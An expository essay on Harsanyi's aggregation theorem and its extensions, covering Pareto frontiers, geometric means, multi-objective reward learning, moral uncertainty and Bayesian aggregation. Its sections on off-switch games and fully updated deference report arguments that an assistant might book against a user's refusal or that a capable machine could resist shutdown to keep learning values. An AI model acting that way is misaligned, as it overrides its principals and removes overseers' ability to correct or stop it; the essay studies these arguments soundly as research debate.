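A related geometric result does not require the aggregate to satisfy any axioms. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option is better for someone and worse for nobody. If we plot options by their expected utilities for A and B, the Pareto-optimal ones form the Pareto frontier. When lotteries are available, the set of achievable points is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Every Pareto-optimal point then maximizes some weighted sum of the two expected utilities, with nonnegative weights that are not both zero.

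The essay *Total utilitarianism is fine* explains this with a picture. For fixed weights, the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Moving the line outward raises the sum, and the best point is where the line last touches the set of achievable points. Conversely, if the set is convex, we can draw a line that just touches it at any point on its frontier, and its slope gives the weights.

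In the main example, x is at (10, 0), y at (6, 6) and z at (0, 10). An even lottery between x and y is at (8, 3), on the line between them. With a weight of 0.6 on A, it scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, which is the maximum, but x and y also score 6. Some weights make this lottery a best choice, but none make it the only one. The compromise y is at a corner of the frontier, so it is the best choice for a range of weights. A point has exactly one touching line only where the frontier is smooth, not everywhere, as the essay claims.

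Without convexity, the result can fail. Suppose the only options are x, z and v, and nobody can randomize. The outcome v, at (4, 4), is Pareto-optimal because x is worse for B and z is worse for A. But whatever the weights, x or z has a weighted sum of at least 5, compared with 4 for v, so no weighted sum selects v. If randomizing is allowed, an even lottery between x and z gives each person an expected utility of 5, so v is no longer Pareto-optimal.

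Some points also require a weight of zero. If the frontier is a quarter of a circle with radius 1, the point (1, 0) is best for A. Moving slightly along the circle gives B something while A loses almost nothing, so any positive weight on B makes a different point optimal. Nascimento notes that such points are Pareto-optimal but not "proper" in the sense used in optimization theory, because one person's gain from moving away from them can be arbitrarily large compared with another's loss.

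The frontier result is much weaker than Harsanyi's theorem because it allows different weights for each menu of options. Take an agent that maximizes the product of A's and B's expected utilities. If it can choose any lottery between x and z, it chooses an even one, at (5, 5), as if the weights were equal. If we replace z with an outcome worth 0 to A and 5 to B, it still chooses an even lottery, now at (5, 2.5), as if A's weight were one third. Both choices are Pareto-optimal, but no single pair of weights is consistent with both. An agent that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must use the same weights for every menu.

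### When the Pareto condition nearly holds

A planner might follow unanimous preferences only approximately. Nascimento examines whether such a planner must still be close to maximizing a weighted sum. Let ε be a tolerance, measured in units of U. The approximate version of semistrong Pareto says that if every component weakly prefers p to q, then

U(p) ≥ U(q) − ε

U(p) is the expected value of U under p. Nascimento proves that this holds if and only if there is a weighted sum W, with nonnegative weights and possibly an added constant, such that U and W never differ by more than ε/2. Harsanyi's theorem is the case where ε is 0.

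One direction is easy. If every component weakly prefers p to q, then W(p) ≥ W(q). U differs from W by at most ε/2 at both p and q, so U(p) ≥ U(q) − ε. The other direction is harder and uses the minimax theorem. Nascimento also shows that the bound is exact when there are finitely many outcomes, so the distance from U to the nearest weighted sum is half the largest violation.

We can calculate this for U = (0, 6, 0, 4) in the four-outcome example. Its largest violation comes from the lotteries we used before. A and B are both indifferent between an even lottery over x and z and an even lottery over y and v, but the expected value of U is 0 for the first and 5 for the second. The nearest weighted sum should therefore be 2.5 away from U. Subtracting 2.5 from the equal-weight average gives (2.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5), which differs from U by exactly 2.5 at every outcome.

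This function needs a tolerance of 5. That is large, because U only ranges from 0 to 6 and a tolerance of 6 would allow any ranking. The result is more informative about a planner who departs from unanimity by a small fraction of the range.

Nascimento still assumes that the components and the aggregate satisfy the axioms of expected utility exactly, so the result doesn't cover an agent that violates independence slightly. It also doesn't guarantee that every component has a positive weight. An approximate version of strong Pareto is not enough for that, and Nascimento has to add a further condition on sequences of lotteries.

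### Two geometric means

The best-known alternative to the weighted average is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. It is low whenever either number is low, so it favours compromises. As with a plain product, the result depends on whether the agent takes expectations before or after combining the utilities. The table compares both orders with the equal-weight average.

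| Option | Expected utility for A and B | Equal-weight average | Geometric mean at each outcome, then expectation | Geometric mean of expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| z | 0, 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| v | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Even lottery between x and z | 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

An agent that takes the geometric mean at each outcome has a single utility function, (0, 6, 0) for x, y and z, so it collapses just as a weighted average does. For these three outcomes it ranks every lottery in the same order as the equal-weight average, because multiplying (5, 6, 5) by 6 and subtracting 30 gives (0, 6, 0). The rankings differ once we add v. The geometric agent values v at 4 and the even lottery between x and z at 0, although A and B both prefer the lottery. This agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so Harsanyi's theorem implies that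 it must violate Pareto indifference somewhere. Here it also violates the ordinary Pareto condition.

An agent that takes the geometric mean of expected utilities avoids this mistake, because the geometric mean rises whenever both expected utilities rise. But the agent violates independence. It is indifferent between x and z, since both score 0. Mixing each equally with z turns x into an even lottery between x and z and leaves z unchanged. Independence requires the agent to be indifferent between the results, but it scores them at 5 and 0, so it doesn't maximize the expectation of any single utility function.

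A geometric mean does not always lead to such violations. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) considers agents that also use a geometric mean to average over outcomes, by raising the value of each outcome to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. The logarithm of this product is the expected logarithm of value, so if all the values are positive, the agent ranks lotteries like an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of value. The same argument covers harmonic means and many others. If an agent uses the geometric mean for both components and outcomes, it can average in either order, and its preferences reduce to a weighted sum of logarithms. This reduction fails when the agent takes ordinary expectations first and then a geometric mean, because swapping those two steps can change the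 result.

Ranking options by geometric mean also requires a zero point for each component's utilities, but not a common unit. Multiplying u_A by ten multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Adding 10 to each of A's utilities doesn't change A's preferences, but the geometric means for x, y and z become 0, 9.8 and 10, and z overtakes y. By contrast, the ranking from a weighted average depends on the units but not on the zero points.

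### Diamond's objection and the case for tossing a coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued that it might be right to give up independence. Suppose A and B both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and we are indifferent between giving it to A and giving it to B. Independence then implies that tossing a coin to decide who gets the dose is exactly as good as simply giving it to A. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a fair chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite this as an objection to applying the axioms of expected utility, particularly independence, to moral judgments.

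Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from the article's subtitle. As d'Aspremont and Mongin observe, he treated the axioms as a norm of rationality for moral preferences as well as personal ones. He held that people deciding for others should meet at least as high a standard as when they decide for themselves. Under the axioms, a coin toss can't be better than both of its possible results.

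The planner could satisfy independence by counting "A gets the dose after a fair toss" as a separate and better outcome. But if A and B care only about getting the medicine, the toss makes no difference to their utilities, so under Pareto indifference it can't affect the aggregate either. The planner can favor fair procedures only if A or B values them or the planner gives up Pareto indifference.

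A concern for equal results, as opposed to equal chances, conflicts with Pareto indifference more directly. Suppose that, instead of the toss for a single dose, a lottery delivers either two doses or none, so that A and B both get 10 or both get 0. Each person has an expected utility of 5 in either lottery, so Pareto indifference makes the lotteries equally good. Someone who cares about equality may prefer the second, because it never leaves one person better off than the other. Taking the geometric mean in each outcome and then averaging over outcomes also ranks the second lottery higher, with a score of 5 against 0 for the toss, while the geometric mean of expected utilities is 5 for both. In *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, Greaves (2016) points out that people who think equality matters in itself have a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions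 on lotteries.

Some writers accept Diamond's conclusion and defend agents that violate independence. They call their view geometric rationality, after a series of essays by Scott Garrabrant. On this view, a group that wants to treat its members fairly may strictly prefer a coin toss to either outcome. StrivingForLegibility treats the equivalence between the different kinds of expectation as an impossibility result, since none of them can represent such a preference. StrivingForLegibility recommends the geometric mean of expected utilities because it can represent one.

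The main difficulty for such an agent comes after the toss. Suppose the coin lands in A's favour. If the agent now compares x with another toss, it scores them at 0 and 5, so it would give something up to toss again. It would do the same after every toss and never hand over the medicine. Defenders reply that the agent should keep to the plan it would have chosen in advance, because B had a fair chance and this remains true after B has lost. Keeping to the plan stops the endless tossing, but it makes the agent's choices depend on events that did not happen. The agent gives A the medicine if it has just tossed a coin, but would not do so if it faced the same two patients without having tossed one.

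*Total utilitarianism is fine* criticizes the motivation for geometric means. Suppose Alice and Bob share 10 kilograms of a good, and each kilogram is worth 1 unit of utility to Alice and 2 to Bob. Maximizing a sum with equal weights gives everything to Bob. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, every division is equally good. No weights make an even split the unique best choice, but maximizing the geometric mean always selects it.

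The essay replies that we like the even split because in ordinary life each extra kilogram matters less than the last. If Alice's utility is the square root of the amount she gets and Bob's is twice the square root of his, the equal-weight sum gives 2 kilograms to Alice and 8 to Bob. A weighted sum can therefore favour dividing the good when the utility functions have diminishing returns. If they are linear, Alice and Bob each like an even chance of all 10 kilograms as much as 5 kilograms for certain, so a planner who insists on splitting the good is more cautious than either of them.

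This is a good reply to anyone whose intuitions about sharing come from diminishing returns, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks fairness between people is separate from each person's attitude to risk. Alice's willingness to gamble with her own share doesn't obviously determine how much Bob's gain should count against her loss.

### Does the theorem concern welfare?

Sen and Weymark raised a similar doubt about what Harsanyi had proved. Harsanyi presented his theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, which says we should maximize the sum of people's well-being. But the utility functions in the theorem represent only people's preferences between lotteries. According to Sen, the theorem therefore establishes "only linearity".

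The difference can affect what we choose. Suppose A's well-being in x, y and z is 100, 36 and 0, and B's is 0, 36 and 100. Suppose both are cautious, so that each person's utility function for lotteries is the square root of well-being. This gives the utilities from the main example, (10, 6, 0) and (0, 6, 10). The sum of utilities is 12 in y and 10 in x or z, but total well-being is 72 in y and 100 in x or z. A planner who maximizes Harsanyi's sum would therefore choose y, while a traditional utilitarian would choose x or z.

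Weymark added that the linear form depends on how we choose to represent preferences. If we assigned each lottery the square of its expected utility for A, A's ranking of the lotteries would stay the same. If we did the same for B, the planner would have to add the square roots of these new numbers, and the formula would no longer be linear, although nobody's preferences had changed.

Harsanyi was not persuaded. He thought Sen was proposing to choose policies exactly as a utilitarian would while refusing to call the utilities welfare, and called this a "camouflage operation". Sen imagined a conversation in which one speaker asks what the welfare numbers stand for, if not choices between lotteries, and the other answers that they reflect introspection.

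Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She argues that before decision theory, people could say which of two outcomes was better for someone, but their use of words like "well-being" did not settle how to measure the differences between outcomes. On this view, it was indeterminate whether A's well-being in the example was (100, 36, 0) or (10, 6, 0), so there was no independent scale for Harsanyi to overlook. He chose one way to make the idea of well-being precise and then showed that, on this measure, overall good is a sum.

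Greaves holds this view of the older vocabulary only tentatively. Her defence would also be weaker if there were another good way to measure differences in well-being, such as counting the smallest differences in pleasure a person can notice. She accepts a separate criticism, that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum of well-being, not the equal weights of traditional utilitarianism.

Fleurbaey and Mongin instead grant Sen an independent scale of well-being. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by the sum of people's well-being, and they assume only that each person prefers sure outcomes that give them more well-being. They also suppose the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying the axioms of expected utility and Pareto indifference. Under some technical conditions, including that people's well-being can vary independently, they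 prove that each person's utility function must equal their well-being, up to a choice of unit and zero point.

The proof compares two descriptions of the utilitarian's own utility function, U. Since the utilitarian ranks sure outcomes by total well-being, U must be an increasing function of that total. By Harsanyi's theorem, U is also a weighted sum of people's utilities, each of which depends only on that person's well-being:

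f(h_A + h_B) = a_A·f_A(h_A) + a_B·f_B(h_B) + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two people's well-being, f_A and f_B convert well-being into utility, and f converts the total into U. Suppose we raise A's well-being by one unit. The left side of the equation implies that the effect on U depends only on the total, while the right side implies that it depends only on A's own level. We can vary the total without changing A's level, by changing B's, so the effect must always be the same size. All three functions are therefore straight lines. Any other planner who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then maximize a weighted sum of well-being, possibly with unequal weights.

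Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that a utilitarian can escape this conclusion by rejecting the axioms or the Pareto principle for lotteries. In the example with cautious people, the traditional utilitarian is indifferent between x and z and prefers both to y. By independence, an even lottery between x and z is as good as x, so it is better than y. But A and B both prefer y, which gives each of them a utility of 6, to the lottery, which gives each an expected utility of 5. So this utilitarian has to give up independence or choose the lottery over y when both A and B prefer y.

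## What averaging several goals does and does not add

People who give an agent several goals often hope that the goals will limit one another. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, expresses this hope about software that learns from rewards. If such software pursued people's preferences, happiness and autonomy at once, the happiness goal would stop it from causing suffering to satisfy preferences, and the autonomy goal would stop it from locking people in a comfortable cage to make them happy. With fixed weights, whether this works depends on the shape of the component utility functions.

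### Splitting a budget

Suppose an agent has 100 units of money to divide between two goals with weights 0.51 and 0.49. If each goal's utility equals the amount spent on it, giving x units to the first goal produces

0.51x + 0.49(100 − x) = 49 + 0.02x

This rises with x, so the first goal gets all 100 units. If the weights were swapped, it would get nothing.

Now suppose each goal's utility is the square root of the amount spent on it. The agent maximizes 0.51√x + 0.49√(100 − x), and it should keep moving money to the first goal until the last unit adds as much there as it would have added to the second. This happens when

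0.51/√x = 0.49/√(100 − x)

so x/(100 − x) = (0.51/0.49)² ≈ 1.083, and x is about 52. The table gives the first goal's share for two other shapes and a more lopsided pair of weights.

| Utility of spending x on a goal | First goal's share, weights 0.51 and 0.49 | First goal's share, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 100 | 100 |
| x | 100 | 100 |
| √x | 52 | 98.8 |
| log x | 51 | 90 |

The agent averages its goals in every row, but it divides the money only when each goal has diminishing returns. Someone with one utility function and diminishing returns from both food and shelter would split a budget the same way.

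Caution about risk has the same source. Suppose the agent can trade its 100 units for an even chance of 210 units or nothing. With linear utilities it accepts, because it expects 105 units. With square-root utilities it refuses, because half of √210 is about 7.2, which is less than √100 = 10 for the sure budget. By the Pareto condition, an agent that maximizes the average never refuses a gamble that every component utility function ranks above the sure option.

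An agent that maximises a weighted average of several goals can be more cautious than an agent with only one of them. If an action gains 10 points for a goal with weight 0.9 and loses 100 for a goal with weight 0.1, the total is 9 − 10 = −1, so the agent declines an action it would take if it had only the first goal. It is still maximising a single utility function, in which the second goal is one term.

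### Values outside the sum

A value that is missing from the sum gets no such protection. Suppose the square-root agent could increase its budget from 100 to 101 units by destroying a forest. Its best attainable utility would rise from 7.07 to 7.11, so it would destroy the forest unless one of its two goals depended on the forest. If the sum also included a utility function for the forest with a weight of 0.01, and destroying the forest lowered that function by 10 points, the weighted loss of 0.1 would outweigh the gain.

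Smith and colleagues accept that their proposal requires people to identify all the fundamental objectives they care about. They also worry that a goal measured on too large a scale can dominate the rest, and they concede that adding goals may make an agent harder to predict.

Scales that balance the goals at first may not keep them balanced as the world changes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers a weighted sum of total and average well-being. In a population of a million, a weight of 1 on the total and a million on the average makes the two terms equal. If the population grows to a billion with the same average and the same weights, the total term becomes a thousand times as large as the average term, and the average has almost no effect on the decision.

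### Compromises that no weights select

Some options cannot be divided like a budget. Suppose a town can build a library, a swimming pool or a small building that houses a bit of each:

| Option | Readers' score | Swimmers' score | Weighted sum with weight w on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 100 | 0 | 100w |
| Pool | 0 | 100 | 100(1 − w) |
| Shared building | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The shared building is like v when x and z are the only alternatives. It is Pareto-optimal, but no weights select it, because the library or the pool always scores at least 50. On a graph of the two scores, it lies below the straight line from the library to the pool, which makes the frontier non-convex.

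This is a defect only if the scores are not really utilities. If they are, both groups prefer an even chance of a library or a pool to the shared building. If the scores instead measure something like hours of use, the town may value the first hours most. Taking the square root of each score before averaging gives the shared building 6.7 and, with equal weights, the other two options 5 each. The shared building now wins for any w between about 0.33 and 0.67, and the town is still maximizing one utility function over outcomes.

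### The case for vector rewards

In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximizing a single numerical reward is enough to produce every kind of intelligence. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that an agent should receive a vector of rewards, with one entry for each objective. They point out that linear weights miss solutions on concave parts of the Pareto frontier, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering, which always puts one objective first and uses the others only to break ties. They also consider vector rewards more general, because a single reward is a vector with one entry.

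Smith and colleagues propose several methods, some of which reduce to a single utility function. A reader of their essay asks whether multi-objective learning is just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. A co-author replies that it would be if the software combined the objectives in the reward, but that theirs first estimates each action's expected future reward on each objective. It combines the objectives only when it chooses an action.

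As with products and geometric means, when an agent combines objectives nonlinearly, it matters whether it takes expectations before or after combining them. Suppose one action gives each of two objectives an even chance of 100 or 0, and another gives each of them 36 for certain. An agent that averages the square roots of the outcomes scores the gamble at 5 and the safe action at 6, so it chooses the safe action. An agent that takes square roots of the expected rewards scores the gamble at √50 ≈ 7.1 and the safe action at 6, so it gambles. Only the first agent has a single utility function over outcomes, because the second violates independence, as does the agent that maximizes a geometric mean of expected utilities.

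A lexicographic agent's goals also don't reduce to a single utility function, but for a different reason. Suppose the agent puts avoiding an accident first and uses performance only to break ties. An agent with a single utility function that subtracts W points for an accident would accept any added accident risk below 10/W in return for 10 points of performance. The lexicographic agent would refuse any added risk, however small, so no finite W reproduces its choices. Its preferences satisfy independence but violate continuity. This works badly in practice, because nearly every action slightly changes the chance of an accident, so performance almost never affects what the agent chooses.

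Some designers therefore put safety first only up to a threshold. Suppose an agent wants an expected safety score of at least 90, and then maximizes expected performance. It prefers a safety score of 90 with performance 1 to a safety score of 100 with performance 0. But if we mix each option equally with an outcome that has a safety score of 80 and performance 0, the expected safety scores become 85 and 90. Only the second meets the threshold, so the agent's preference reverses, which violates independence too.

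Eckersley gives up completeness instead. In population ethics, several plausible principles together can rank a series of possible populations in a circle, each at least as good as the one before and the first better than the last. No complete ranking can satisfy all the principles, so Eckersley suggests leaving at least two comparisons open. If only one were open, transitivity would settle it from the others. An agent with such a partial ranking cannot be maximizing a single utility function, because a utility function ranks every pair of options. But the agent may have no best option. It could then do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or look for a better option, though Eckersley finds none of these ideal.

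| Method | Does it rank all lotteries by one utility function? |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights on rewards | Yes |
| A curved function of each outcome's rewards | Yes |
| A curved function of expected rewards | Not in general: it can violate independence |
| Lexicographic ordering | No: it violates continuity |
| A safety threshold on expected scores | No: it violates independence |
| A partial ranking | No: it violates completeness |

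Vamplew and colleagues also cite the game theory result that games with vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy, and every ordinary game with finitely many players and actions has one. If every player turned each outcome's payoffs into one number and maximized its expected value, the game would be an ordinary one. So a finite game with vector payoffs can lack an equilibrium only if some player does something else, such as applying a curved function to expected payoffs.

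Their argument from biology is weaker. They note that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, and infer that an animal could not combine the two in one reward signal. This is good evidence against adding raw pain and hunger signals with constant weights. But a single function can take the animal's condition as an input and assign more value to food when the animal is starving.

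Keeping rewards separate has a practical advantage even when an agent's choices match those of a single utility function. Software that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost at once when people change the weights, whereas software that has seen only the combined reward has to learn again. The reader who questioned Smith and colleagues adds that people can inspect the separate scores and change how they are combined while the software is running. None of this affects how the agent ranks lotteries while the weights stay the same.

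### Uncertainty between moral theories

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend weighting moral theories by one's credences, the probabilities one gives them. Their rule is called maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where a theory's choiceworthiness function measures how good each option is according to that theory. For an option A and theories T₁, …, Tₙ, the rule maximizes

EC(A) = P(T₁)c₁(A) + … + P(Tₙ)cₙ(A)

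This has the same form as a fixed-weight average, so someone who follows the rule ranks options by a single function as long as her credences stay the same.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins illustrates the rule with a lottery winner who could give money to the Malaria Consortium or to her family. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, which scores the charity at 1,000 and her family at 10, and a credence of 0.6 in a theory with special duties to relatives, which scores the charity at 40 and her family at 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and her family's is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40.

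So she should give to the charity, although she thinks the theory that favours her family is more likely to be true. The same holds whenever her credence in the impartial theory exceeds 20/1,010, or about 2 per cent. Makins calls this swamping. The same feature of averaging lets a small chance of doing something terrible outweigh a large chance of a minor benefit, which many people find attractive. The result also depends on the scales, since dividing the impartial theory's scores by 100 would make her family the better choice.

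The rule has trouble with theories that have no numerical scores, such as the Ten Commandments. Makins proposes replacing each theory's scores with how strongly the person would desire each option if the theory were true. Someone only partly moved by morality would then not have to use a theory's enormous numbers. The proposal still averages the new scores by credence, so the result is also a single utility function. Acting only on the most probable theory would favour the lottery winner's family, but that too amounts to using a single utility function, with a weight of 1 on that theory and 0 on the rest.

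### The value of learning

Credences differ from other weights because evidence can change them. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximizer never expects to lose by learning something for free before making a decision. The reason is that she could always ignore what she learns and choose as she would have done anyway. If p(E) is the probability of learning E, then

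Σ p(E) × (best expected utility after learning E) ≥ best expected utility now

with the sum running over everything she might learn. Good's proof assumes that she is certain to update by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities, and that learning changes neither her options nor her utilities.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same reasoning in 2017 to argue that machines that are uncertain about human preferences would let people switch them off. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) explains their model with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A software assistant called Rob can book an expensive hotel for Alice, and Rob's estimate of the utility to her is uniform between −40 and 60. Booking it without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob proposes the hotel and waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice wants it, with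 an average utility of 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

The advantage shrinks as Rob becomes more confident. If the estimate is uniform between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Neth then supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, because she misspeaks, lies or deceives herself. Obeying her answer is now worth

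0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which is below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Rob then does better by booking without asking. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because an assistant that has to obey the answer gives up an option. If Rob could hear the answer and then decide freely, listening would never do any harm. But with ε at 2 per cent, a refusal would still leave the hotel with an expected utility of about 2.8, so Rob would listen to Alice and book it anyway.

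Neth also notes that some decision theories that relax independence can require an agent to refuse free information. So an agent that avoids collapse by violating independence may lose Good's guarantee.

### Fully updated deference

A comment in *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* observes that uncertainty about the utility function matters only while there is still something to learn about it. *The problem of fully updated deference* uses this fact to argue against the hope that moral uncertainty will make an AI system defer to people who want to shut it down.

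Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with a machine that gives equal probability to three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, someone lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue is wrong and gives each of the other two theories a probability of one half. Suppose that fully satisfying the correct theory is worth 1 and that satisfying one theory does nothing for the other. The machine then expects 0.5 whether it backs one theory or divides its efforts equally between them. It should let people switch it off if they would then achieve more than 0.5 by the correct theory's standard. With a hundred equally likely theories, its own guess would be worth only 0.01, so it should defer even to people who are quite bad at getting what they want.

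But the machine may also be able to resist being switched off, study people until it knows which theory is correct, and then act on that theory. If it is much more capable than people, this is worth nearly 1. Since it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist now.

Giving the machine uncertainty that no observation can resolve would not prevent this. Once an agent has nothing left to learn, the probabilities of the remaining utility functions act as fixed weights, so it takes their weighted average and behaves as if it had always had that one function. If human behaviour is no evidence about which theory is true, the machine also has no reason to think that people would do better than it would.

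Russell replied that the objection depends on a bad choice of initial probabilities. He argued that a machine that still has something to learn will generally act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. It could become certain that people want paperclips only if its initial probabilities had excluded everything else. Even excluding the exact truth need not be disastrous if the machine allows for something very close to it. A utility function that gives people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had would probably serve them far better than their own unaided efforts. A commenter on *The problem of fully updated deference* adds that people who switch off one machine could then build a better one, which makes deferring more attractive than the original comparison suggests.

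Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute had raised the objection, answered that a machine stops investigating when it expects the drawbacks of gathering more evidence to outweigh the benefits, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected the average utility function at that point to be far from human values for any learning rule people currently know how to write down.

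Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing can correct. Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero, so a value the machine has ruled out from the start is as unprotected as one left out of a weighted sum. If one of its theories of those values is correct and the evidence can identify which, resisting the off switch to learn may even serve people well by their own standards. Yudkowsky allowed that a good enough learning rule might produce a machine that does what people want, but pointed out that the machine still wouldn't let them switch it off if they had written the rule wrong.

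## Averaging when the beliefs differ too

A fixed-weight average is equivalent to a single utility function only when all its components use the same probabilities. But people who share a trustee or a government usually disagree about facts as well as about what they want.

We can call the earlier option, which leads to x if it rains (state 1) and to z if it doesn't (state 2), the bet. A gives state 1 a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1, so each expects a utility of 9 from the bet and 6 from y. An agent that averages their expected utilities therefore prefers the bet to y, whatever the weights. With equal weights it also prefers the bet to x and z, which are worth 5 each. An agent that first averages the utility functions with equal weights values the bet at only 5, so it chooses y.

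### Belief-adjusted weights

Write f(s) for the outcome that option f leads to in state s, and pᵢ(s) for the probability that component i gives to that state. The average of the expected utilities is

V(f) = Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₛ pᵢ(s)uᵢ(f(s))] = Σₛ [Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(s)uᵢ(f(s))]

We can still add up the products in either order. But the probability now depends on i, so it can't move out in front of the inner sum, and within each state it acts as part of the weight. To turn the result into one expectation, let q(s) = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ(s) be the average probability of state s, and multiply and divide by it:

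V(f) = Σₛ q(s) [Σᵢ (wᵢpᵢ(s)/q(s)) uᵢ(f(s))]

Each component's weight in state s is now its original weight times the probability it gave to that state, divided by q(s) so that the weights add up to 1. A different q would change the total weight in a state but not the ratio of A's weight to B's.

With equal initial weights, q is 0.5 for both states. A's weight in state 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and the combined utilities are as follows:

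| | Weight on A | Weight on B | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The best plan is the bet, x in state 1 and z in state 2, which has value 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9. The agent still weights A and B equally when it compares whole plans, but within a state it acts as if it favours whoever thought that state more likely.

Weights that stay the same in both states can't reproduce this. An agent that sees the state and then applies the same weights either way will choose the same outcome in both states, unless two outcomes tie. Whether or not there is a tie, at least one party expects no more than 6.

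### Critch's theorem

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) extends this to a machine that acts for two parties and observes the world over many steps. If the machine can choose between plans at random at the start, every Pareto-optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own beliefs. Critch proves that, under such a plan, each party's weight at a later step is its initial weight multiplied by the probability that party gave to the observations so far, given the machine's actions.

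The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands, unseen, on A with probability w_A and on B otherwise. If it lands on A, the world works as A believes and A's utility function is the correct one, and likewise for B. A plan's expected utility in this imaginary world is the weighted sum of the two parties' expectations, so the best plan is the one a single ordinary agent would follow there. That agent would use each observation to update its beliefs about the coin by Bayes' rule, which multiplies w_A by the probability of the observation according to A.

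In Critch's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether its camera will show the cake as red or green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Giving the whole cake to whoever predicts the colour correctly has an expected value of 27 for each, so both prefer this to an even split.

With more observations, the weights can move further or back. Suppose our machine chooses once, after seeing two independent signals, and A expects each signal to be "1" with probability 0.9, while B expects this with probability 0.1. After two 1s, the weights are in the ratio 0.81 to 0.01, so A has almost 99 per cent and the machine chooses x. After one signal of each kind, the ratio is 0.09 to 0.09, and the machine chooses the compromise y. If A and B had the same beliefs, every observation would multiply both weights by the same number, so the ratio would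 never change and the machine would maximize the fixed weighted sum from Harsanyi's theorem.

Critch describes the machine as settling bets between the parties. The weights can also be read as probabilities that each party's whole outlook, factual beliefs and values together, is correct. Someone who behaved like the machine might feel that they were answering a moral question by observing the world. As Critch acknowledges, this reading is unnatural, because a good weather forecast is no evidence that the forecaster's values are right. In ordinary moral uncertainty, a person changes her credences in moral theories only because of evidence about those theories.

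The theorem assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn from him before betting against him. Critch also warns that people may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. Suppose A tells the machine that state 1 has a probability of 0.3. In state 1 the weights are then in the ratio 0.3 to 0.1, so the machine still chooses x. In state 2 the ratio is 0.7 to 0.9, which gives A a weight of about 0.44, and the machine switches from z to y. By A's real beliefs this plan is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, so A gains by lying, while B's expected utility falls from 9 to 5.4.

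### Why one belief and one utility function are not enough

For the agent that takes the bet, x is worth 9 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, even though neither A nor B cares which state occurs. In Savage's theory, an agent has one probability for each state and one utility for each outcome, whatever the state. Several economists have asked whether an aggregate can have this form and still respect unanimous preferences.

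In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group whose beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and whose values depend only on its members' values. They proved that if the group also respects unanimity about beliefs and always chooses Pareto-optimal options, it must take its beliefs from a single member, a dictator.

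In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) worked directly with preferences in Savage's framework. Under some technical assumptions, only dictatorial rules satisfy weak Pareto conditions, and no rule satisfies strong Pareto. Mongin gives a sharper version for two people in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. If their probabilities differ and their utility functions are not rescalings of each other, an aggregate that meets the ordinary Pareto condition must copy one person's beliefs and utilities completely.

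The running example shows why. By Harsanyi's argument, an aggregate that respects unanimity must value options by a weighted sum of A's and B's expected utilities. It therefore weights u_A and u_B in the ratio 9w_A to w_B in state 1, and w_A to 9w_B in state 2. If the aggregate has only one utility function, these ratios must be equal, so w_A or w_B must be zero. Strong Pareto rules this out because it requires both weights to be positive.

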